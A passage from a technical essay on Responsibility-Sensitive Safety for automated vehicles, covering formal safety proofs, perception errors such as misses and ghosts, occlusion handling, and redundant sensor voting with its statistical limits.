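Both examples assume that the pedestrian also makes a proper response. A child who doesn't notice the car and keeps accelerating for a second and a half covers 2.25 metres, ending up well outside the 50-centimetre circle. The fifth RSS rule still requires the car to avoid a crash if it can, but the proof no longer guarantees that this is possible.

### Road users hidden from view

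A driver who says "But I couldn't see him" after an accident is often told that he should have been more careful. To make this reply precise, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an object's exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight to it. The ordinary rules apply from then on. Before then, the car must assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any possible speed, unless that would be an "unreasonable situation".

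A car pulling out from behind a building can't see far along the main road. If it had to allow for a hidden car approaching at any speed, it could never pull out. RSS therefore treats speeds above a set limit as unreasonable and lets the car assume that hidden vehicles stay within it. The limit depends on the road and on who has priority. Similarly, a car passing a parked bus may assume that nobody will come out sideways from behind the bus faster than a set speed. A car must also keep to the limit itself where others can't see it.

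The second kind arises only if someone has already broken the rules. For example, three cars are in one lane, and the first is stationary. The second swerves around it at the last moment, and the third, which was keeping a safe distance from the second, hits the stationary car. To rule this out, the third car would have to keep enough distance to stop for a stationary obstacle, which is about 45 metres at 30 metres per second with strong brakes. Drivers on fast roads commonly keep less. RSS lets the third car assume that the second is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption is false, the third car must brake or swerve, but it may crash without being responsible.

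The exposure time depends only on geometry. If a pedestrian is standing in plain view and the software fails to detect them, their exposure time has already passed, so the rule about hidden road users does not require the car to slow down.

With these definitions, the paper proves that no collisions can occur if all road users comply with the rules, a result the researchers call "utopia is possible". The main step is to show that this holds even when road users are hidden from each other. If a third road user blocks the view between two others, it must keep a safe distance from both, and this is enough to keep those two safe from each other. The written proof considers only views blocked by another road user, although the paper's first example of a hidden road user involves a building.

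In their discussion of driving policy, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly assume a "utopic sensing state, that faithfully represents the world around us without any limitations". The paper thus describes two ideal conditions, one in which every road user complies and one in which perception makes no mistakes. Later, they drop the second and argue that redundant sensors can make up for each other's errors.

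### Objections about brakes, ice and traffic

The formula can fail even if the object list is perfect, because the front car's position and speed don't determine its maximum braking rate. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, part of a project funded by Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. They note that better tyres, upgraded brakes or a driver with strong legs can make a car stop faster than expected, and a boulder falling in front of it would stop it faster still.

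If the front car in the example above brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that was 40.4 metres behind and does only the minimum that RSS requires now needs 5 metres more than it has, and it hits the front car at about 23 km/h. Under RSS the front car is responsible, because it braked harder than the model allows. If the regulator had set b_max at 10 m/s², the rear car would have been following too closely and would have been responsible.

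Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, but reply that a high value for b_max makes everyone keep longer distances, even though it covers more of the cars on the road. In the extreme case, a car must treat the one in front as if it were standing still. The safe distance in the example then rises from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. If cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly this distance, a lane carries about 1,020 of them an hour instead of 1,590. The researchers want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

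Koopman and colleagues point out that the rear car's braking also depends on friction with the road, and that a car brakes less effectively downhill because gravity pulls it forward. A car that can brake at 0.7 g on the flat (g is the acceleration of a falling object, 9.8 m/s²) manages only about 0.6 g down a 10 percent slope. If ice limits it to 0.1 g on the flat, it can't slow down on that slope. Tyres also have less grip for braking in a bend, because they use some of it to turn the car. The two cars may be on different surfaces as well. On a snowy road, the front car's tyres may be on a cleared track while the rear car's are slightly to one side, on ice.

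Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a response time of half a second. The distance is about 40 metres if both cars have good brakes on a dry road, but 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the car in front can brake at more than 1 g. A single formula that is safe in all conditions would therefore require an unacceptable 727-metre gap even on a summer's day.

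Koopman and colleagues' solution is to divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, which they call micro operational design domains. One might be a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a steep road with patches of ice. Each set has its own limits on braking and its own proof. The car estimates which set it is in and switches between them, so the proof holds if the estimate is right. They admit that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". To some extent it is, since a car that mistakes black ice for a wet road will use a proof that doesn't apply to the road it is on. But the method keeps safe distances practical, and engineers can test how often the car picks the wrong set.

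They also found a gap in the original formula. The proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, but a car with good brakes may follow a heavy truck. Suppose both again travel at 20 m/s, with the rear car braking at 8 m/s² and the truck at no more than 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car stops well short of where the truck does. But the rear car is faster until it reacts, and it closes in by about 1.9 metres before its better brakes take effect. If it was following at one metre, it hits the truck while both are still moving. The corrected formula adds a check for this case.

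Pedestrians who break the rules are harder to handle than trucks, because no formula for following distance applies to them. If a child might run out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead, a car with the response time and minimum braking of the main example can go no faster than about 23 km/h to stop in time, or 14 km/h if the gap is 5 metres ahead. Mobileye makes the same point with a child on a fast electric bike. To be sure of stopping for that child, a car would have to drive down every residential street so slowly that it blocked traffic, which no human driver does. Mobileye concludes that society must decide how much risk is reasonable.

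Koopman and colleagues would let the decision depend on context. A car could drive normally past parked cars in the middle of the night, go more slowly when children are nearby, and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the road. This seems closer to what good drivers do than one fixed limit. But it replaces a worst-case bound with an estimate of how likely a child is to appear, so the proof covers only children accounted for in that estimate.

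### From avoiding crashes to reaching a goal

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) reformulated the model in mathematical logic. Each RSS rule pairs a condition that a car can check now with a proper response that it can carry out from now on. The rule must ensure that there is no collision if the condition holds, the car carries out the response, and others behave responsibly. The response must itself be responsible, so that other cars can make the same assumption about this one.

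Hasuo proves the first requirement for two cars in a lane, with a cleaner version of the argument above. The second requirement has only an informal argument, because "don't cut in recklessly" and the other principles have no exact definition. Each of the many traffic scenarios also needs its own rule and its own proof. Hasuo advises putting the existing rules into a doer-checker design, where they protect the car in the scenarios they cover. In the remaining scenarios, the ordinary planner operates without a guarantee.

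RSS also has nothing to offer a car that needs to get somewhere. Suppose a car in the fast lane has to stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. It could obey RSS perfectly by keeping its distance and driving past. Goal-aware RSS, which *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes, adds the goal to the theorem. It uses a logic called dFHL, whose statements have the form

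[P] α [Q] : S.

This means that if P is true when the program α starts, then α finishes, Q is true at the end, and S is true the whole time. For the car on its way to the shoulder, S is "no collision" and Q is "stopped at the right place".

Researchers derive the rule by working backwards. To stop at the right place, the car must enter the shoulder slowly enough and far enough before that place. This requirement becomes the goal of the preceding lane change, which needs a certain speed and large enough gaps to the cars in the target lane. The last step backwards gives a condition that the car can check while it is still in the fast lane. If the condition holds, the car can complete the manoeuvre safely. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to junctions. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous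 Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) returns to the pull-over rule and models a safety architecture in Event-B, a method for building verified models in small steps.

### IEEE 2846

Mobileye contributed RSS to an effort by IEEE, the engineers' association, to standardize such assumptions. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, came out in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that any safety model for automated driving must at least consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains the idea with the example of a pedestrian on the pavement. A human driver could expect the pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or could go by experience of what pedestrians usually do.

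The standard doesn't require anyone to use RSS, and a car may comply with it and still be unsafe. IEEE's working group states that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios" and that perception and prediction errors are out of scope. An amendment approved in 2025 keeps both limits. In 2024, IEEE also issued a guide to choosing and validating values for the assumptions. Most of the disagreement about braking rates and pedestrians concerns these values. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) supports RSS as an answer for planning, but argues that the industry still needs an equally adequate one for perception.

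A Chinese industry standard from 2019 follows RSS more closely. According to Mobileye, the standard's definitions of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response come from RSS.

### RSS in cars and tests today

Mobileye says its cars' driving policy is based on RSS. In *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026), the company lists RSS as one of two safety frameworks behind Mobileye Drive, its self-driving system. The other is an architecture in which an independent layer checks every driving decision. Mobileye (2026) reports that vehicles with Mobileye Drive account for more than 60 percent of the valid German permits for testing cars that drive themselves under set conditions without human backup. The company also plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027.

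The inventors of RSS no longer rely on the proof alone to argue for safety. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements: the system as a whole must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requires the kind of statistical test that their 2017 paper called naive for showing safety far beyond the human level. Showing that a system matches human drivers takes far fewer miles, and the failure rate of the whole system includes perception errors, which the proof does not cover. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system under EU rules. Mobileye (2026) says the year-long review covered processes, policies and the organization of safety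 responsibilities, which is different from checking the RSS proof.

Other groups use RSS for purposes that its inventors didn't have in mind. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, let a test car offload its trajectory planning to a computer at the roadside or in the cloud. This saves energy and computing power on board, but the wireless link lengthens the response time. In the main example, increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1 second would raise the safe distance from 40.4 to 56.5 metres. A gap of 50 metres to the car ahead is therefore safe with the onboard planner but dangerous with the remote one. Dehler and colleagues call such a situation "guarded". The car may go on using the remote planner but gets the onboard planner ready, and it switches back before the gap becomes too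 short for the onboard planner as well. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car.

RSS also helps testers decide whether a simulated crash was the tested car's fault. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a system that generates dangerous behaviour by another vehicle. To attribute a crash, the researchers replay that behaviour with a reference driver's reaction in place of the tested car's. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the tested car should have avoided it too. RSS is one of three reference drivers, but the main one is a model linked to a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The researchers chose it partly because it brakes gradually as the danger grows, as human drivers do, whereas RSS switches from safe to unsafe at a single distance.

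## Which perception errors a proof can absorb and which defeat it

The proofs for robots and for RSS compare a measured gap with the distance the vehicle needs. If perception gets the gap or a speed slightly wrong, requiring a longer distance can make up for the error and keep the proof valid, but only if the maximum error is known in advance.

### Errors that a longer distance covers

Mitsch and colleagues prove this for a robot that doesn't know exactly where it is. Their model gives the robot a true position, which governs its motion, and a measured position, which its controller reads. In each cycle the measured position can be anywhere within a distance Δ of the true one. The robot may accelerate only if its measured distance to every obstacle is greater than

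v²/(2b) + V·v/b + Δ + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V)).

This is the earlier condition for passive safety with Δ added. Adding Δ is enough because a position error of at most Δ can make the gap look at most Δ longer than it is. The theorem covers errors in the robot's own position, but the same arithmetic applies to errors in the obstacle's position, since only the gap between the two matters. For the car and the walking pedestrian in the earlier example, an error of up to half a metre raises the required distance from 20.1 to 20.6 metres.

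Another theorem covers a robot that measures its own speed inaccurately. Its controller adds the largest possible error to the measured speed and uses the result in every calculation. Speed errors add more to the required distance than position errors do, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. In the same example, an uncertainty of 1 metre per second raises the required distance to 22.6 metres. A third theorem covers brakes that deliver only part of the force the controller commands.

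Each of these theorems requires the error to stay within guaranteed limits. Mitsch and colleagues accept other descriptions of the error, such as a bell curve, only if they have fixed cut-offs. The proof must hold for every measurement the model allows, however unlikely, and a bell curve without cut-offs allows errors of any size.

Engineers can take the limits from a sensor's specification or from experiments, but such limits often hold only most of the time. Mitsch and colleagues note that using them gives a probability of safety instead of a guarantee. For example, if 99.9 percent of measurements are within half a metre of the true value and the car takes ten a second, about one measurement every 100 seconds will fall outside the limit. Most of these will do no harm, but the theorem no longer guarantees that none will.

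Koopman and colleagues also decided against putting probability distributions into the RSS equations, and chose their narrow sets of driving conditions instead.

### The RSS example with wrong inputs

In the main RSS example, two cars travel at 20 metres per second and the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 metres. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, the formula gives the front car a braking distance of 30.25 metres instead of 25. The computed safe distance drops to 35.1 metres, which is 5.25 metres too short. If the front car then brakes as hard as the model allows and the rear car does only the minimum the model requires, they collide at about 23 km/h.

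If the error is never more than 2 metres per second, the car can prevent this by subtracting a margin of 2 metres per second from every measurement of the front car's speed. For a measured speed of 20 metres per second, this lengthens the safe distance by 4.75 metres, which is small enough to be practical.

A front car that disappears from the object list is more expensive. If it is missing for one second, just as the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car starts its proper response one second late. The effect is the same as one more second of response time:

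| How long the front car is missing | Effective response time | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.6 s | 43.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 1.5 s | 73.4 m |
| 2 s | 2.5 s | 109.4 m |
| Permanently | Unlimited | No gap is enough |

A one-second miss adds 33 metres. The rear car covers 20 of them at its original speed, and the other 13 come from accelerating, which its planner may well make it do if the lane ahead looks empty. The table assumes the car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s².

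If the rear car was following at exactly 40.4 metres and then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 58 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops 6 centimetres short of the front car. Braking harder than the proof assumed can therefore prevent a collision despite a perception error, but the proof covers neither outcome because its premise was false in both.

A company could make the proof cover a car that goes undetected for one second by setting the response time to 1.5 seconds. Its cars would then always have to stay 73.4 metres, or nearly four seconds of travel, behind the car in front. No response time covers a car that perception never detects, because a car missing from the list of detected objects doesn't limit acceleration.

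### Why some errors have no useful bound

Adding a margin Δ to the required distance does not protect against a missed object, because the safety check never measures a distance to it. To cover missed objects, the margin would have to allow for an undetected pedestrian anywhere, including one metre in front of the bumper, so the car could never move.

The effect of a wrong class can be bounded, but the bound may require a much larger safety distance. One of Mitsch and colleagues' models gives each obstacle its own top speed, so that a robot can pass stationary objects more closely than moving ones. If perception takes the pedestrian for a post, which has a top speed of zero, the required distance falls from 20.1 to 15.8 metres. The safe alternative is to assume that every object can move as fast as the fastest class. If that is a cyclist at 8 metres per second, the car may accelerate only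 if it is at least 32.8 metres from every post. No extra distance can compensate for a red traffic light that perception reports as green, because the car then proceeds as if it had priority.

Placing a vehicle in the wrong lane is a similar error. In the earlier example by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a vehicle is stopped 150 metres ahead, and the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more if they are in the same lane and the car can't change lanes in time. An error of 5 metres along the road hardly matters, since the car would need to brake at 3.1 m/s² from 145 metres, but the same error sideways can determine whether it has to brake hard at all.

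Treating every vehicle within 5 metres of the lane as if it were in the lane would make the car brake for traffic in the next lane and for cars parked beside the road. Demanding more accurate sensors doesn't solve the problem either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a 10 percent error achievable, which is 15 metres at 150 metres, but they consider a 10-centimetre error unrealistic for reasonably priced sensors.

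One proposal is to measure sideways position in lane widths from the centre of the lane, and distance along the road as a percentage. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a sideways error of 5 metres is 1.4 lane widths, which is clearly serious, while the same error along the road is only about 3 percent. Cameras suit this method because they capture the lane markings and the vehicle in the same image. The method doesn't help much with a vehicle parked across the line, where a few centimetres can make the difference between blocking the lane and leaving it clear.

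### "Probably approximately correct" sensing

Since the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues judge sensing by the decisions it leads to. Let Q(s, a) be a score for how good action a is in the true situation s. A car that knew s would choose the action with the highest score. A real car has only an estimate of s, and it chooses the action that would be best if the estimate were right. Its sensing is approximately correct if

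Q(s, action chosen from the estimate) ≥ Q(s, best action) − ε,

where ε is the loss that the developers are willing to accept. It is "probably approximately correct", a term from Leslie Valiant's theory of machine learning, if this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Developers can set several pairs of ε and δ, so that gross mistakes have to be much rarer than mild ones.

By this standard, placing the stopped vehicle 5 metres too near is a small mistake, but placing it at the roadside is a large one. The paper also proves that if the score never changes by more than L times the error measured in lane widths, then keeping that error below ε/L with probability 1 − δ is enough.

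Developers can test the definition on recordings of human drivers, without letting the car drive itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a reasonable driving policy has little effect on what the sensors encounter, so a company can repeat the test after every major update.

They introduce the definition for comfort, however, and it would be weak as a safety requirement. A missed object, a ghost or a misread light that affects the decision simply counts towards δ. The definition also ignores whether mistakes come one at a time or in a row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a planner that makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If δ is one in a million, it may make one bad decision about every 28 hours. An isolated bad decision lasts a tenth of a second, during which the car in the RSS example travels about 3 metres. But the same δ also allows ten bad decisions in a row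 every 280 hours, which could be a one-second miss during which the car travels 33 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a separate safety target of one accident-causing failure per billion hours and rely on independent sensors to meet it. They expect measurement errors to contribute little to the total, because a car that drives comfortably usually leaves much more than the minimum distance.

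### Hidden space and space wrongly believed clear

A planner can allow for an undetected pedestrian if its input shows which parts of the road the sensors can't see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) treats all such space as possibly occupied. The planner sets limits on where a hidden road user could be and how fast they could be moving, computes everywhere they could get to, and keeps a manoeuvre available that avoids all those places. In three junction scenarios with blocked views, this prevented every collision and still let the car make reasonable progress.

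Later methods are less cautious because they also use what the car saw earlier. Suppose a car sees an empty alley before a van blocks its view. If pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second, one second later nobody can be more than 2 metres inside the alley, so the rest is still clear. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine this reasoning with a planner that accounts for what the car may see next. The car can approach a blind corner with one plan for an empty road and another in case somebody appears. Their method guarantees that the car avoids collisions with possible hidden road users, and they demonstrated it in a simulated scenario. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) also uses predictions of where hidden road users could be, but it filters the commands of any controller instead of checking whole trajectories.

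These methods, like the RSS rule for hidden road users, do not protect a pedestrian whom the software overlooks in plain view, because they treat a place as empty if the sensors can see it and perception reports nobody there. Using earlier observations can prolong the mistake, because if the overlooked pedestrian then walks behind the van, the planner may still treat the space behind it as empty.

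Fog and glare fall between these two cases. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five image-recognition models detect stop signs, mainly in simulation. Fog and low sun impaired the models most, but the models also did worse when the sign was far away or partly covered. The researchers require the models to recognize the sign with enough confidence while the car still has room to stop. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, they put the stopping distance at 25.8 metres on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt.

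These distances suggest how a proof could cover poor visibility. If fog limits reliable detection to 30 metres, the car can treat everything beyond that as hidden and drive slowly enough to stop within 30 metres, which on the wet road means about 35 km/h. Passive orientation safety, one of the four definitions by Mitsch and colleagues, already contains a rule of this kind. But the car has to estimate its detection range correctly, because if it overestimates the range in fog, it will again treat unseen space as clear.

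### Ghosts and needless braking

If perception reports an object that isn't there (a ghost), the guarantee that the car won't hit anything in front of it still holds, but the car may be hit from behind. The safety check treats ghosts as real obstacles, so a ghost that appears closer than the stopping distance makes the car brake as hard as a real obstacle would.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² because its sensing system reports a harmless situation as dangerous. A human driver is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s², they hit the car at 36 km/h. Under RSS, the driver would be responsible, because the model allows the front car to brake this hard and they were following too closely. But the crash would not have happened without the perception error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore call this kind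 of error a "safety-critical ghost" and treat it as a safety failure, alongside the safety-critical miss.

Braking only for objects that persist over several frames reduces braking for false detections, but it also delays the response to real objects. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames adds 0.2 seconds to the response time, which lengthens the safe distance in the RSS example from 40.4 to 46.7 metres.

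Better perception can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Check Your Blind Spots* compared several ways of choosing where to run an object detector on 155 simulated routes, each run three times, with a braking controller that acted on the detections. The paper's own method, which uses hypothetical objects to find where a detection would matter to the planner, had the fewest needless hard-braking events and the fewest failures to brake when necessary. It had 2 preventable collisions in 465 runs, compared with 6 for a detector that processed the images at full resolution, but these numbers are too small to show that it is safer.

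### Inserting errors into a simulated car

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car, traffic and lidar, and ran a neural network to detect objects in the lidar data. They then introduced perception errors by altering the detected objects to imitate the effect of physical objects that an attacker might place near the road to fool the lidar.

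The result went to two simple controllers, an emergency brake that triggered when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds and a cruise control that kept at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. Neither has a safety proof, so the experiment shows how errors spread through a typical controller but not how they would affect an RSS check.

The researchers ran six traffic scenarios 120 times each without errors, and report no collisions in highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles. They then inserted four kinds of error:

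| Inserted error | Main result |
|---|---|
| The car ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | Collisions in 27.3 percent of highway-following runs |
| A phantom obstacle appears | Emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs |
| Distances appear 20 percent too long | Braking 0.5 s late on average, with time to collision under 1 s in 18.7 percent of runs |
| Detections flicker on and off | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4 percent of runs |

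The collisions in the first row happened after the missing car reappeared. The controller treated the car as a new object and restarted its assessment, so it braked 0.6 seconds late on average. In the RSS example, a delay this long would increase the required gap from 40.4 to 59.8 metres. Most of the phantoms that triggered emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

Ganiuly and colleagues also tried some simple safeguards. Requiring an object to persist for three frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced collisions in the first row from 27.3 to 9.4 percent of runs, though journeys took 6.8 percent longer. The slowdown works because flickering detections reveal that something is wrong, but a car that was never detected produces no flicker to trigger it.

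The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In the runs without errors, the emergency brake triggered 6.1 percent of the time, even though the shortest reported time to collision was 1.6 seconds, above the brake's 1.2-second threshold. The results also depend on how long the inserted errors last, and the study doesn't measure how often real perception makes errors of that length.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) supports the distinction between errors that a margin can cover and errors that it can't. The researchers inserted six kinds of false perception in an open-source simulator. Missed detections, blind regions, phantoms, delays and angular drift all made collisions significantly more likely. Linear drift reduced the smallest distance to other objects but did not significantly increase collisions in the tested scenario. Angular drift was plausibly more harmful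 because its effect grows with distance. At 150 metres, an error of 1.9 degrees moves an object 5 metres sideways, enough to put it in the wrong lane.

### Ranking errors by the braking they demand

Standard scores for object detectors count a missed car in a distant lane the same as a missed car directly ahead. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes alternatives based on the consequences of an error. One compares the actions RSS permits in the perceived scene with those it permits in the true scene. Another compares how severe the outcome of the car's actions could be at worst.

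*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each perception error. They ran three existing detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of recorded drives, and compared the results with human-checked labels, without inserting errors or simulating any driving.

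For a missed object, their measure is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. If the object's speed is constant, the braking rate needed at a given moment is

u²/(2(R − u·t)),

where u is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance to the object, and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For the car travelling at 14 metres per second towards a standing pedestrian, this gives 6.2 m/s² at 20 metres, which the car can manage. At 8 metres it gives 26 m/s², which no ordinary car can.

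For a ghost, the measure is the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. In one recording, a ghost stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, and braking for it would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s. This measure reflects disruption better than danger. It ranks a ghost requiring braking at 1.5 m/s² over 12 seconds above one requiring 6.4 m/s² over 1.5 seconds, although the sudden braking seems more likely to cause a rear-end crash. A third measure gives the sideways acceleration the car would need to steer around the object.

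Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for critical ones. Ranking perception systems by their number of errors can also give the wrong order. On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more ghost cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but the total loss of speed would have been a third smaller because its ghost cars required less braking. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, produced only 3,440 ghost cars but missed more real cars than the other systems.

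The number of dangerous misses is much less certain. Kaul and colleagues score an object only if it could collide with the car, and their main test for this ignores lanes and road boundaries. About 90 percent of the missed cars counted as critical under this test on nuScenes were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter test, which predicts a single path for each vehicle, cut the count of critical misses from 2,946 to 47, though it can overlook collisions that happen only if someone changes course. Some of the "missed" objects had also been detected, but more than 2 metres from their true position, and a planner might have coped with those. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, not for certifying that a car is safe.

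## Independent sensors as support for the perception assumption

No safety margin helps when perception misses a pedestrian altogether, but a second sensor might detect them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this idea to address perception errors. Their target is one accident-causing error per billion hours of driving. The average American driver spends less than 300 hours a year on the road, so testing a perception system directly against the target would require recording some 3.3 million cars for a year. The researchers instead propose combining several less reliable systems, so that one can make a mistake without causing an accident.

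### A vote among three subsystems

In this scheme, engineers separately build three perception subsystems that use different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar. Each subsystem classifies the situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. If the cameras miss a pedestrian but radar and lidar detect them, the car brakes. If only lidar reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car drives on.

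The car therefore overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it, and brakes for a ghost only if at least two report one. Let p be the highest probability that any subsystem makes a safety-critical miss in an hour of driving, and assume the same limit for ghosts. If errors were independent, like throws of separate dice, two given subsystems would both miss with probability at most p². Real sensors may fail together more often than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call two errors A and B "one side c-approximate independent" if

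P(A and B) ≤ c · P(A) · P(B).

Exact independence satisfies this with c = 1, and a larger c lets the errors coincide more often than chance would predict. The bound on the vote follows in three steps:

1. Two given subsystems both miss with probability at most cp².
2. There are three pairs of subsystems, so the majority misses with probability at most 3cp².
3. The same holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

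If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets the target. The company then only has to show that each subsystem makes an error of each kind at most once in 100,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that on the order of 100,000 hours of data, rather than a billion, are enough. About 330 average American drivers together drive 100,000 hours in a year.

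A test of 100,000 hours is somewhat too short even if the errors are independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate that for 95 percent confidence, an error-free test must last about three times as long as the interval it is meant to prove. So after 100,000 hours without a miss, the company can conclude only that p is below 3 in 100,000. Since the bound contains p squared, it rises ninefold, to 5.4 errors per billion hours. Recording 300,000 hours would fix this, but estimating c is much harder.

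### How independent the subsystems have to be

With p at one in 100,000, the bound meets the target only if c is below about 1.7. If one subsystem has missed a danger, the probability that a second one misses it too is at most cp. For c = 1.7, this means that radar may miss only about one in 60,000 of the dangers that the cameras miss.

| Share of one subsystem's errors that another repeats | c | Hours between critical errors of the combined system |
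|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (independent) | 1 | At least 1.7 billion |
| 1 in 60,000 | 1.7 | At least 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | At least 17 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | At least 1.7 million |
| All | 100,000 | 50,000 |

In the last row, the three subsystems always fail together, so the vote is no better than a single subsystem, which produces a miss or a ghost once every 50,000 hours on average. If they share one error in 100, the combined system makes errors at least 33 times less often than a single one. That is much safer, but still far short of one error per billion hours.

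To measure c, a company has to observe errors that two subsystems make together. In 100,000 hours of recordings, the cameras miss about one danger. If radar detects it, the company can still barely tell whether the shared error rate is one in 100 or one in 60,000. To be 95 percent confident in the lower rate, it would need radar to detect all of about 180,000 dangers that the cameras had missed. At one miss per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take 18 billion hours, while testing the combined system directly against the original target would take 3 billion.

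Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar result for two subsystems. Even if the true correlation between the subsystems' errors is zero, a company needs about as much data to prove that the correlation is low enough as it would need to test the whole system directly. The company could instead measure how often the subsystems share milder errors, which are more common, but it would then have to assume that dangerous errors overlap no more than milder ones.

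Engineers can also include dependence between sensor errors in the statistical model. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes two models for deriving a separate target for each redundant channel. The binomial model treats sensor errors as independent, and the beta-binomial model allows for dependence. The review finds that the method's effectiveness depends heavily on the architecture and the choice of sensors. Allowing for dependence gives more cautious targets, but engineers still have to specify how strong it is.

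### Why sensors might fail separately

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that c should be small, but they don't estimate it. Radar works well in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects may cause errors. Cameras have trouble in bad weather but are unlikely to be affected by metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but in different ways. A camera may miss an object, while lidar may report a ghost because its light reflects off particles in the air. The scheme counts misses and ghosts separately, so these two errors don't add up to a wrong majority, and the radar reading decides the result.

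This holds only if lidar's errors in fog are false detections. Fog also weakens the light that returns from real objects, so lidar can miss the same pedestrian that the camera misses. The two would then outvote a radar that had detected the pedestrian.

The researchers also argue that a subsystem impaired by fog can report that high speeds are dangerous, which makes the car slow down. If a ghost then causes a needless emergency stop, it is unlikely to hurt anyone at low speed.

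*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings, partly supports the assumption that sensors fail independently. It finds the assumption reasonable for isolated conditions, such as direct sunlight that blinds a camera while radar continues to measure distances. The assumption is less reasonable for software faults, which can freeze or delay data before the car combines it, and for calibration faults, in which the car's record of where its sensors point is wrong. Calibration faults can shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally.

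### Causes that sensors share

Two sensor subsystems can have independent errors in both fog and clear weather and still fail together far too often. Suppose one hour in 100 is foggy, and critical misses happen only in fog, where each subsystem has a one-in-1,000 chance of a miss per hour. Over all hours, p is one in 100,000, as before. The probability that two subsystems both miss is one in a million in a foggy hour, and so one in 100 million over all hours. Exact independence would give one in 10 billion. So c is 100, and the bound for the vote is 60 times the target, even though neither subsystem's errors affect the other's.

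The same calculation applies to anything that makes some situations harder for several sensors at once. An unfamiliar object, such as an overturned trailer, may be missing from the training data of all three subsystems. A parked van blocks the view of cameras and lidar mounted close together on the roof. If two subsystems use the same map to decide which lane a vehicle is in, an outdated map can make both choose the wrong lane.

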